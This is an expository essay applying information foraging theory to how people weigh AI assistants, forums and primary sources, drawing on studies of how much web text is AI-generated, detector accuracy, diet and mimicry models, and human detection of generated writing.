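# How people look for reliable information on a web full of generated content

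## What information foraging theory says

A person who takes low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack has a headache and wants to know whether they can also take ibuprofen. They can look in three kinds of places on the web. An AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or a summary inside a search engine, will answer in its own words within seconds. A health forum is a curated community, a site whose members write, check and remove content under shared rules, and someone there has probably asked the same question before. The third is a primary source, the body or document the advice comes from, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Information about Taking Ibuprofen and Aspirin Together*, patients may use both drugs, but ibuprofen may interfere with aspirin's benefit for the heart, so they should ask a doctor about the timing. A more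 technical FDA document gives the interval: someone on immediate-release aspirin should take a 400 mg dose of ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after the aspirin, or at least 8 hours before it. The risk is likely to be minimal with occasional use.

The person could get the right answer in any of these places, but the places differ in how long it takes and how easily the person can tell that the answer is right. Information foraging theory is an account of how people make such choices. It treats someone looking for information much as a biologist treats an animal looking for food, assuming that they have limited time and try to get as much as they can for their effort. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed the theory in the 1990s at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto. They had in mind people searching large collections of documents written by other people. Software can now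 write similar documents at almost no cost, and it is an open question how people will divide their attention and trust among assistants, communities and primary sources as a result.

### From food to documents

Information foraging theory grew out of optimal foraging theory in biology, which Nwagwu (2024), in *Thirty-two years of research on information foraging theory*, traces to ecologists such as MacArthur and Pianka in 1966. An animal that gets more energy for less effort is more likely to survive and breed, so evolution should favour efficient feeding habits. According to Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, a biologist has to specify three things to turn this into predictions: a decision, such as which prey to chase or how long to stay in one place; a currency for measuring success, usually calories; and constraints, the physical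 and biological limits on what the animal can do. The biologist can then work out which behaviour would bring in the most currency.

Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, kept this scheme but replaced calories with the value of information. They compared a person typing a query to a wolf hunting prey, and a person setting up a filter for incoming news to a spider building a web and waiting. They had also watched professional market analysts pass references to one another so that nobody would miss an important document, and compared them to hunters who go out in groups when food is uncertain. Pirolli and Card (1999) gave a fuller statement of the theory in *Information foraging*, published in *Psychological Review*. They assumed that people, when they can, will change their strategies or their surroundings to maximise their rate of gaining valuable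 information.

Bryant reports that Pirolli attributes people's skill at finding information to mental mechanisms that evolved for finding food and were later used for information too. The theory could hold without that claim if people learn to search well from experience, but then a great deal depends on what they learn.

### Rate of gain, patch, scent and diet

The quantity that the forager tries to maximise is the rate of gain. In its basic form it is one ratio:

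R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the total value of the information obtained, T_between is the time spent getting to sources, and T_within is the time spent reading them. The formula leaves out physical effort because it is so small, and mental effort because it tracks time closely enough for time to represent it. Suppose the aspirin patient wants three facts: whether the drugs can be taken together, which to take first, and how long to wait. An assistant that supplies all three after ten seconds of typing and fifty seconds of reading yields three facts a minute. If the FDA document takes four minutes to find and two to read, it yields the same facts at half a fact a minute. These figures are invented to illustrate the kind of difference the theory works with.

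A patch is a place where information is clustered. For the patient, it might be a forum thread, a page of search results or a conversation with an assistant. Reaching the next item in a patch takes less time than moving to another patch. Web pages are clustered in this way. In a survey of more than 600 million pages that Bryant cites, Eiron and McCurley found that three quarters of links led to other pages on the same site. According to the theory's marginal value theorem, a forager should leave, roughly, once the patch yields less than the average available elsewhere.

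Scent is the set of cues from which a person guesses a source's value before reading it. The patient looking at search results has to choose using titles, snippets, web addresses and ranking. In another study that Bryant describes, Card and colleagues recorded people doing tasks on the web and found that the participants tended to stay on a site as long as such cues pointed to more useful material. A cue's usefulness depends on its validity, meaning how often following it turns out to be the right decision.

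The last of the four terms is diet, the set of source types that a person is willing to read when they come across them. A patient who reads only official pages is following what *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) calls a specialist strategy, and one who reads anything that mentions both drugs is following a generalist strategy. Which is better depends on how much useful information each type of source provides for the time it takes to read, compared with what the person could find in that time by skipping it.

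*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies these terms to the choice between an AI assistant and a community, in a study of blind people looking for help with technical problems. Searching accessibility forums took a lot of effort because the cues were weak and the threads were poorly organised. AI tools had the stronger scent at first and became the easier place to start, but participants routinely switched between the two.

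### The Scatter/Gather study

Pirolli and Card first applied the theory to Scatter/Gather, an experimental program for browsing large text collections. The program sorted documents into ten groups by the similarity of their wording and displayed a short digest of each group, made up of its most common words and the titles of its three most typical documents. The user picked the promising groups, and the program combined them and sorted their documents into ten new groups. After a few rounds the groups were small enough for the user to go through the titles and save the relevant ones. The test collection held 742,833 documents, including newspaper articles, wire reports and technical abstracts, so at the start each digest represented tens of thousands of texts. In the theory's terms, each group was a patch, its digest provided the scent, and the groups the user chose made up the diet.

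In 1996 Pirolli, Schank and colleagues reported an experiment with sixteen adults, most of them Stanford graduate students, in *Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection*. Eight used Scatter/Gather and eight used an ordinary word search to find documents on a range of topics. The topics came from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups test search systems on shared collections. TREC's experts had already listed the relevant documents for each topic, an average of 865 for easy topics and 46 for hard ones. Scatter/Gather did badly as a search tool. Even the users put under time pressure took about twice as long as those with word search. Scatter/Gather users saved 5.4 relevant documents per topic, compared with 10.4 for word search users, and 13 of their 48 searches ended with nothing saved. They did seem to learn more about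 the collection, since they came up with more search words of their own afterwards.

In *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, Pirolli (1997) used the theory to predict the choices people made inside the program. He modelled the user as a predator who ranks the groups by the share of relevant documents in each, divided by the time needed to go through it. The predator takes groups from the top of the ranking and stops when one more would lower the average rate of finding relevant documents. The model predicted that people would choose more groups when the topic was easier, and they did. The predicted numbers were within about 25% of the observed ones, a respectable result for a model that Pirolli called coarse.

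Users had to guess the share of relevant documents from the digest, so Pirolli also tested whether scent could explain their guesses. He compared the words of each topic with the words of each digest in three ways, from a simple count of shared words to a model of how strongly one word calls another to mind. Across 151 choices by eight users, all three measures predicted the chosen groups much better than chance.

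The theory also predicted that people become choosier when more good material is available, because a mediocre source is then no longer worth the time. Pirolli found the expected pattern in 533 choices. On screens where the groups were better overall, the best group that a user left unchosen was also better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures come from the same screen. When every group on a screen is good, the rejected ones will tend to be good however people choose.

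### Relevance and truth

The experimenters had settled several things in advance that are open when a patient searches the web, including the goal. Each participant had a paragraph describing exactly what to find, whereas much ordinary searching is vaguer. Pirolli and his colleagues asked 2,188 web users to describe a recent time they had found something important online. Bryant reports that a quarter had been looking for a particular fact, document, product or download, 51% had been comparing or choosing, and 24% had been trying to understand a subject. Goals also shift as people learn. The patient may start by looking up a headache and end up wondering whether the daily aspirin is a good idea, which can make a page useful that was irrelevant five minutes earlier.

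The theory also depends on searchers adapting reasonably well. Pirolli and Card did not assume perfect rationality. They expected people to make good-enough choices with limited time and knowledge, and used the optimum to describe where adaptation would lead if nothing blocked it. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a failed prediction can mean either that people adapted badly or that the researcher chose the wrong currency. For a different reason, Azzopardi and Roegiest doubt that foraging is the right model once people can generate text to order, a practice they call "information farming".

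The larger difficulty is the theory's currency, its measure of value. In principle, this measure can account for whether information is true. Pirolli defined the value of information by its practical effect, and Bryant repeats his example of a shopper who finds the same product at a lower price on a price-comparison site. The information is worth the saving minus the cost of looking. If the listing is wrong, there is no saving, and the information was worth nothing or less. The Scatter/Gather work, however, measured value by the number of relevant documents, and a document is relevant if it bears on the question. A page that tells the patient to take ibuprofen 30 minutes *before* the aspirin would count as relevant even though it is wrong, and a patient who follows it may lose some of the aspirin's protection.

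TREC later took up this problem. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, describe a contest in which assessors judged web pages on questions such as whether to put ice on a burn. They rated each page separately for usefulness, support for the treatment, and credibility. The organisers then combined the ratings into a single order of preference. Useless pages scored zero, and incorrect ones scored below zero. Pages that were useful, incorrect and highly credible ranked last, since readers are most likely to act on them.

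Ranking pages by relevance did little to keep harmful pages out. The organisers scored each system on how closely its results matched an ideal list of helpful pages and, separately, a list of harmful ones. A standard method that ranks pages by matching words scored 0.122 for help and 0.144 for harm. One entry that re-ranked those results with a language model raised the help score to 0.195, but the harm score also rose, to 0.153. The best systems scored about 0.298 for help and only 0.040 for harm, but people had first rewritten the questions by hand to agree with the known right answer, so the knowledge of what was true came from outside the search.

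The measure of gain therefore has to include reliability, and how much this changes it depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose, in the invented example, that one in ten of the assistant's answers is worthless while the FDA document is always right. The assistant still yields an average of 2.7 facts a minute against the document's 0.5, so a forager who wants speed would stay with it. The document becomes the better choice only if the harm from each wrong answer outweighs the value of 22 facts. A wrong answer about heart medicine might do that much harm, but one about films hardly ever would.

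The patient is poorly placed to make this calculation. An animal learns fairly soon what a type of food is worth by eating it. A reader learns at once how long a page took and how clear it was, but may learn much later, or never, that it was false. For example, the patient's headache lifts even if they take the pills in the wrong order. Bryant describes a similar problem among military intelligence analysts, who rarely get feedback on their work because the outcome becomes known only long afterwards. The organisers of the TREC track add that searchers may not be able to tell correct information from incorrect, and may make a bad decision based on a page they found useful. People in this position would probably adapt quickly to differences in speed and convenience, but slowly, if at all, to differences in accuracy.

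### Trust, reliance and generated content

Trust is the belief that a source is accurate, while reliance is acting on what it says without checking. They often go together, but whether people check also depends on how hard checking is and how much a mistake would matter. A patient with a bad headache at two in the morning may follow an assistant's advice that he only half believes, because the pharmacy is shut and the risk seems small. Another may fully trust the FDA and still call her doctor, because a mistake would be serious. A survey about which sources people believe measures trust, and a count of website visits measures attention, but neither measures whether people checked the information before acting on it.

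Generated content, meaning text, images or other media that an AI model produced wholly or mostly, is also distinct from unreliable content. A model can restate the FDA's interval correctly, and a forum member can misremember it. The web pages in the TREC contest date from April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and many of them gave harmful advice. Readers therefore can't infer the share of pages that are false from the share that a model wrote. But generation can change how useful certain cues are. Clear, well-organised prose used to take some effort to write, which made it a modest sign of care, but a model produces it as readily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

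## How much of the web is generated, and how much of it people meet

How often people come across a type of source while searching (its encounter rate, in foraging theory) depends partly on how common that source is. Estimates of how much of the web is generated text range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers have counted different things. A large share is called saturation, but the term means little unless one knows whether the share is of all pages, new pages, or the pages people see.

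### All pages, new pages and new articles

The lowest estimate covers pages of every age. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 copies made between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), and the researchers counted every page that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. Many of the other pages were older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

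The second figure, 35%, rests on far fewer pages. According to the Pew Research Center, where the researchers work, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. At most about 1,500 pages in the July sample therefore had dates, and some of those are older than ChatGPT. The dated pages are also not a random subset, because blog posts and news articles usually have a date, while shop pages and company home pages often don't. If generated text is more common in blogs than on undated pages, 35% is too high for new pages as a whole.

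In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at about 35%, the share of newly published websites that a detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. But they dated pages differently. They sampled the Internet Archive, which keeps successive copies of web pages, and dated each page by its earliest copy. They then ran the longest paragraph of each English page through a commercial version of Pangram, leaving out pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. An old page first archived in 2025 would count as new, which lowers the share. The close match with the Pew figure is partly luck, since these samples end in May 2025, more than a year before Pew's.

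Both counts include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited, so the share that a model wholly or mostly wrote must be lower.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which counted only articles and listicles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. It called an article primarily AI-generated if detectors attributed most of the text to AI writing or assistance. These made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and the share has stayed near half since early 2025. A model can write an article from little more than a title, and articles can earn advertising money, so the share is probably higher among articles than among new pages overall.

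The three results are compatible if most of the web predates ChatGPT's release. The two Pew figures fit together if a little over a quarter of all pages date from after it. All the estimates are far below a 2022 forecast from Europol, the European police agency. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol expected 90% of online content to be generated by 2026.

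### What the detectors get wrong

A detector can flag human writing or miss generated writing, but false alarms have little effect on these estimates. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must have been human-written, so false alarms account for at most about one point of the Pew study's 10%. For Graphite's study, GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* gives error rates below 2% in both directions. When about half of the articles are generated, errors of that size nearly cancel out. GPTZero sells one of the three detectors that Graphite used.

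Misses are the bigger problem, because detectors often do worse on ordinary web pages than on test collections. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing generated text. Pangram missed 31% of them, assuming all 105 were generated. Some detectors miss more text from newer models. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) built test websites with models released in 2026. Their method, which relies on the open detector Binoculars, missed every site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector made no mistakes in a smaller test on 1,320 pages, half of them from a newly updated AI website builder.

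The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, dating from 2019 to 2026. It corrected for false alarms, measured on pages archived before 2022, and for misses, measured on texts of known origin. It estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone the estimate was 32.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the Pew study's 10% from a month earlier, especially as both teams used Open Pangram.

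Some of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of what Common Crawl had captured. If none of those pages were generated, and the detector caught 72.5% of generated English text, as it did in tests, an uncorrected count across all the captured pages would still be about 15%, compared with Pew's 10%. The Pew researchers also seem to have used a stricter cut-off, since theirs flagged about 1% of early pages while Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5% of early English ones. A stricter cut-off misses more generated pages, so Pew's figure is probably too low for pages with a substantial amount of text.

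The studies also seem to disagree about whether the share of generated text is still growing. Graphite found a plateau, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. Both can be right, because if a steady half of new articles are generated, the generated share of all pages still rises as they join older pages written mostly by people. That share also rises faster when generated sites publish more. A study by He and Govindan looked at established sites that had switched to mostly generated text. The Internet Archive picked up 2.3 times as many new pages from the typical one after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times as many for similar sites that hadn't switched.

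### Where the generated pages are

Generated text is much more common on commercial sites than on university and government ones. The two studies that measured this found different levels of it but ranked the four main types of web address in the same order.

| Address ending | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
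| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The lowest percentages in the Pew column are close to the detector's false-alarm rate. The .gov figure represents about five flagged pages out of 669, and some of those may well be human-written. This is too little evidence to conclude that government sites contain almost no generated text, but the difference from .com is large in both studies. Most of the gap remained after Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and number of incoming links.

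They also ranked sites by how many others link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves well linked. In the top group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. In the bottom group, the share was 27.5%. The two least-linked groups, which include the sites of dog walkers, roofers and pizza restaurants, accounted for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021. Few people come across most of these pages, so a random sample of the web overstates how much generated text a typical reader sees.

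### What people meet

The gap between what is published and what people consume is easiest to see in music, because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks arrive each day, making up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). The company judged 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent and refused to pay for them. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of generated music make up less than half a percent of all streams.

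Low consumption of generated music doesn't show that listeners dislike it, because they seldom come across it. Deezer keeps the generated tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and each day's uploads compete with decades of older recordings.

The gap is smaller in search results. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 wikiHow article titles and collected the top 20 results for each. They judged whole sites, using 15 pages from each, because a detector's mistakes on single pages tend to average out. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of generated text. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. These figures are minimums, because the detector misses text from the newest models and they could not classify more than two thirds of the sites Bing returned.

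Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median rank of 12 against 11. Graphite's figures for Google are similar. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, 86% of top results were human-written, so about one in seven were generated. Half of new articles are generated, but search results also include pages from before 2022, so the generated share of results would be below half even if Google ignored who wrote them. The lower share therefore doesn't by itself show that search engines favour human writing, although some have taken it as a sign that they do.

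AI assistants also cite generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four assistants 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, and checked the sources each one cited. One question, like the aspirin patient's, was whether two medicines could be taken together. Pangram classified about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages whose text the researchers could retrieve as AI-generated. The true share is probably higher, given how many generated pages Pangram missed in the researchers' own test. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The 25 most-cited sites, among them Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the generated pages. Nearly all the other generated pages came from sites the assistants rarely cited.

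These studies counted what search engines and assistants displayed, not which pages people opened. They also leave out the assistant's answer itself, which is the generated text its users are most certain to read. Someone who reads only that answer reads only generated text, even if people wrote every source behind it. Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of American adults use chatbots, and that 24% of all adults use them daily.

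### What generated text does to quality

Most Americans expect generated text to make the web worse, and Dolezal and colleagues tested whether it has. They surveyed US adults about six possible harms. For each harm, they chose a measurable sign and checked whether it became more common in their monthly samples as the share of AI-generated and AI-assisted text rose.

The evidence supported two of the fears. One was that the range of ideas would shrink, which 60.9% of respondents believed. The researchers compared the meanings of pairs of pages and found that AI-generated and AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were. The other fear was that writing would become artificially cheerful. AI-generated and AI-assisted pages averaged 0.70 on a scale of positive sentiment, while other pages averaged 0.34.

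The researchers did not find the same support for the fear about truth. A clear majority of respondents said they were seeing false information more often as AI content spread. (The reported figure is 75.1%, but the shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110%.) In the monthly samples, however, the rate of factually incorrect statements did not rise significantly as generated text became more common. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.19. Although 83% of respondents believed that individual writing styles were disappearing, the researchers found no significant evidence of this. They also found no significant evidence that pages were linking less to outside sources or using more words to convey less content.

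This finding is only partly reassuring. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to pass the usual significance test, so a modest rise in errors could have gone undetected. The samples also represent what people published, and false pages could still be over-represented among those that searchers see. Even so, the finding does not support the common assumption that a web with more generated text must be less accurate.

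The loss of variety could affect searchers in a way an error rate doesn't measure. A second page helps the aspirin patient if it adds to the first or independently confirms it. If both pages came from the same model, the second may do neither, and their agreement could make a wrong answer look well supported. It is unclear how often this happens, because Dolezal and his colleagues compared random pages on all sorts of subjects, whereas the patient would compare pages that answer the same question.

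## Choosing what to read when unreliable pages look reliable

About one in seven of the sites in He and Govindan's search results consisted mostly of generated text, so the aspirin patient will probably come across some of them and has to decide which results to open. Biologists describe decisions like this with the diet model, which specifies when a forager should take the food it has just found and when it should leave it and keep looking. In its simplest form, the model implies that poor pages do readers no harm, however many there are, but only if readers can tell at a glance what kind of page they are looking at.

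### The diet model

The standard version comes from a 1986 book by the biologists David Stephens and John Krebs, and Pirolli and Card adopted it for information. Imagine a reader who searches for S minutes, not counting the time spent reading. Sources of type i turn up λ_i times per minute of search, so the reader meets λ_i × S of them. If each is worth g_i and takes t_i minutes to read, the type adds λ_i × S × g_i to the total gain and λ_i × S × t_i to the total time. When one adds up all the types in the diet and divides gain by time, S cancels out:

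R = (sum of λ_i × g_i) / (1 + sum of λ_i × t_i)

The 1 in the denominator is the minute of searching itself.

Adding another type to the diet raises the reader's rate of gain only if the new type's own gain per minute of reading, g/t, is higher than the old rate, R. This is because the new rate is a weighted average of R and g/t, so it lies between them. The new type's encounter rate affects only the weights, so it changes the size of the gain or loss but not its direction. Maurer, in *Extensions of Optimal Foraging Theory for Insectivorous Birds*, credits the result to Charnov (1976), who also showed that under the best diet a forager always takes a given type or never takes it.

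Suppose the reliable pages on a question are worth 10 units each, take five minutes to read, and turn up once every ten minutes of searching. A reader who opens only these gains 10 units every 15 minutes, or about 0.67 per minute. The search also turns up thin generated pages, each worth 1 unit and taking two minutes to read, or 0.5 units per minute. (Their thinness is an assumption of this example and doesn't follow from their being generated.) Since 0.5 is less than 0.67, the reader should skip them however often they turn up.

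If reliable pages become half as common, the rate from reading only those drops to 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4, and the thin pages become worth reading even though they haven't changed. The ecologists MacArthur and Pianka drew the general conclusion in a 1966 paper, featured in Current Contents' *This Week's Citation Classic* (1988), that diets should be broad when food is scarce and narrow when it is abundant.

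Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's about a woman who runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10, and one junk message in a hundred offers something that saves her $10. Any message takes a minute to read, so reading junk is worth an average of 10 cents a minute. If she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, reading only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, so she should read the junk too. If she gets eight, reading only orders earns her about 16 cents a minute, so she should ignore the junk however much of it arrives.

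Animals roughly follow the model. Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, offered five captive birds profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm on a moving belt. When both kinds were rare, the birds took either. When the profitable pieces came more often, the birds ignored the unprofitable ones, no matter how many went past. But they changed their behaviour gradually, whereas the model predicts a sudden switch. The researchers suggested that the birds spent some time sampling to find out what was available.

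Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports similar successes and failures across the field. Foragers do prefer food that yields more energy for the time it takes to handle, and even a critic of the theory found support for this in over 75% of the relevant studies. But experiments have consistently contradicted the all-or-nothing rule, and the evidence is mixed on whether a food's own abundance matters. Stephens and Krebs had tabulated 125 studies of the diet model and its companion model for patches. Only 11 unambiguously matched the numerical predictions, though most of the 125 had not set out to test them. The model therefore predicts the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size.

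### When recognition takes time

The woman in Pirolli's example can ignore junk without losing time because she knows at once which messages are orders. According to Stephens, the diet model assumes that the forager recognises each type of item on meeting it and takes no time to pass it over. On the web, passing over a page does take time, because the aspirin patient may have to open it and read several paragraphs before realising that it never answers the question.

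Recognition cost is the time a reader needs to tell what type of source they have met. If it is s_i minutes for type i, then λ_i × s_i is added to the denominator for every type the reader meets, including types they reject. In the original case, a reliable page turns up every ten minutes and takes five minutes, including the time to recognise it. Suppose four thin pages also turn up per minute of search, and each takes 15 seconds to recognise. They add a minute of sorting to every minute of search, so the rate from reading only reliable pages falls from 1 / 1.5 to 1 / 2.5, or 0.4, the same rate as when reliable pages became half as common. The abundance of thin pages now lowers the rate even if the reader rejects them all, because recognising each one takes time.

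At a rate of 0.4 units a minute, a thin page is worth finishing once the reader has recognised it, because it yields 0.5 units a minute. But a reader who will finish every page has no reason to sort them, and can save the 15 seconds that sorting takes.

| Situation, with four thin pages per minute of search | Units per minute from reading only reliable pages | Units per minute from reading everything, unsorted |
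|---|---|---|
| Reliable page every 10 minutes, instant recognition | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Reliable page every 20 minutes, instant recognition | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Reliable page every 10 minutes, 15 seconds to recognise a thin page | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Birds also stop being selective when recognition is slow. In *Optimal prey choice and discrimination time in the great tit*, Houston, Krebs and Erichsen (1980) put large and small pieces of mealworm inside drinking straws. The birds chose only large pieces when the straws were clear, but four of the five took both sizes when the straws were opaque. The fifth bird could tell the sizes apart so quickly that, according to the model, being selective was still worthwhile. By this reasoning, a person who reads whatever comes up is not necessarily careless, because sorting may take them more time than it saves.

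Readers, unlike the birds, can go where other people have already done the sorting. Suppose a site's members remove every thin page but also lose a quarter of the reliable ones. A reader there meets 0.075 reliable pages per minute of search and gains 0.55 units a minute, slightly more than from reading everything on the open web and much more than from sorting it alone. If the site lost a third of the reliable pages, the reader would gain only 0.50 units a minute and would do better to return to the open web. A source that people recognise by name can therefore be worth using even if it leaves out many reliable pages.

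### Mimics

A reader who wastes time on a thin page eventually finds out that it was thin, but may never find out that a page was a mimic, an unreliable source that looks like a reliable one. Stephens points out that types of prey depend on what the forager can perceive, so two species that look alike to a predator are a single type. The same applies to pages. Suppose the original example also has one mimic for every reliable page, and each mimic takes five minutes to read and contains nothing of value. A reader who can't tell them apart reads both, and their rate of gain falls from 0.67 to 0.5. But this reader thinks every mimic was worth 10 units, so their rate seems to have risen to 1.0 and they have no reason to search differently.

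Biologists studying mimicry have mostly focused on the Batesian form, in which a harmless species resembles a poisonous or stinging one. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp benefits when predators avoid it, whereas the owner of a misleading page benefits when people read it. But predators and readers both have to decide whether to act on a sign that is sometimes wrong. Oaten, Pearce and Smyth (1975) studied the predator's decision in *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*, using mathematics for deciding when an uncertain signal is good enough to act on.

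Applied to a searcher, the calculation needs five quantities. Take any cue that a patient might use to judge a health page, such as a professional layout or a list of references. The hit rate, H, is the share of reliable pages that have the cue, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unreliable pages that have it. Let q be the share of all pages that are unreliable, B the benefit of acting on a reliable page, and C the cost of acting on an unreliable one. Over many pages, a person who follows the cue gains (1 − q) × H × B per page and loses q × F × C. The gains are larger when

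H / F > (q / (1 − q)) × (C / B)

If 90% of reliable pages and 30% of unreliable ones have the cue, a reliable page is three times as likely to have it. If trusting an unreliable page does as much harm as trusting a reliable one does good, the cue is worth following until 75% of all pages are unreliable. If imitators copy the cue until 60% of unreliable pages have it, it is worth following only until 60% of all pages are unreliable.

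These limits depend heavily on the stakes. If wrong advice about heart medicine does ten times as much harm as right advice does good, the original cue stops being useful once 23% of pages are unreliable, and the copied cue once 13% are.

A cue that is hard to copy can be useful even if most reliable pages lack it. Suppose the patient knows the web addresses of a few hospitals and government agencies, and that 30% of reliable pages but only 1% of unreliable ones are on those sites. The ratio is 30, and with equal stakes the cue is worth following until about 97% of pages are unreliable. Even if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the limit is 75%. But the patient passes over seven in ten reliable pages, which makes searching slower.

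A misleading page needs to copy only the features of a good page that readers look at. Similarly, Kikuchi and Pfennig note in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* that many animal mimics resemble their models only imprecisely.

Research on predators also suggests that readers might test a page's content when its appearance becomes a less reliable cue. According to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, predators may taste prey to find out whether it is toxic when its markings become an unreliable guide. A reader can similarly look up a claim elsewhere, but this takes much longer than glancing at the layout, so unreliable pages that look reliable increase the time needed to judge every page that resembles them.

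In a simulation in *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry* (Dill, 1975), the predator became less willing to try possibly toxic prey when other food was easier to get. If people behave the same way, they will be most willing to act on doubtful pages when they know of nothing better.

Either way, the change is likely to be slow. In *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, Getty and Krebs changed the mix of prey available to great tits without warning. The birds adjusted how often they attacked in the direction signal detection theory predicted, but they did so late. Their behaviour at any moment suited the average conditions of the past several hours, including some of the previous day. Readers get much less feedback than the birds did, so they could take far longer to stop relying on a cue.

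### How well people recognise generated text

Some readers judge a text partly by whether it seems to be written by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon customer reviews that accuse a book of being machine-written, but leaves open whether the reviewers recognise generated text or only think they do. It also reports that 4,600 participants in six earlier experiments were right 50–52% of the time when judging whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves, and that training in other research raised accuracy only to about 55%.

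More recent experiments have mostly found the same. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. People did best with voices and worst with text, where only 2 of 24 results were clearly better than guessing. But this count makes people look worse than they were, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, and many studies had very few. In a study by Goodman and colleagues, two raters identified generated application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but under Ramos's method even a perfect score from two raters could not have counted as clearly better than guessing.

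A larger experiment found that people can tell generated text from human writing slightly better than chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them generated, in ten genres. The participants were correct about 59% of the time and hardly improved with practice. Two automated detectors reached 88% on the same texts.

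People who know what to look for are much better at telling generated text from human writing. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) set out to find the upper limit of human accuracy at this task. Their 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across nine languages. They found that human and generated text differed most in concreteness, cultural nuance and variety.

The most detailed evidence on whether experience with AI helps people spot generated text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They gave freelance workers 60 articles, half from American publications such as the *New York Times* and half written by a model to the same headlines. Four workers who didn't use AI for writing flagged 56.7% of the generated articles but also 51.7% of the human ones, and still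 rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five who regularly used AI for writing flagged 92.7% of the generated articles and only 4.0% of the human ones. These five went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to escape detection, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

In the signal detection formula, the inexperienced workers' ratio of hits to false alarms was 1.1, so their suspicion was almost useless as a cue. The experienced workers' ratio was 23. Like the great tit that could quickly tell large pieces from small ones, they can benefit from being selective when most people wouldn't.

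Inexperienced workers were suspicious of any unusual word and of a neutral tone, both of which are common in professional writing. Experienced workers looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

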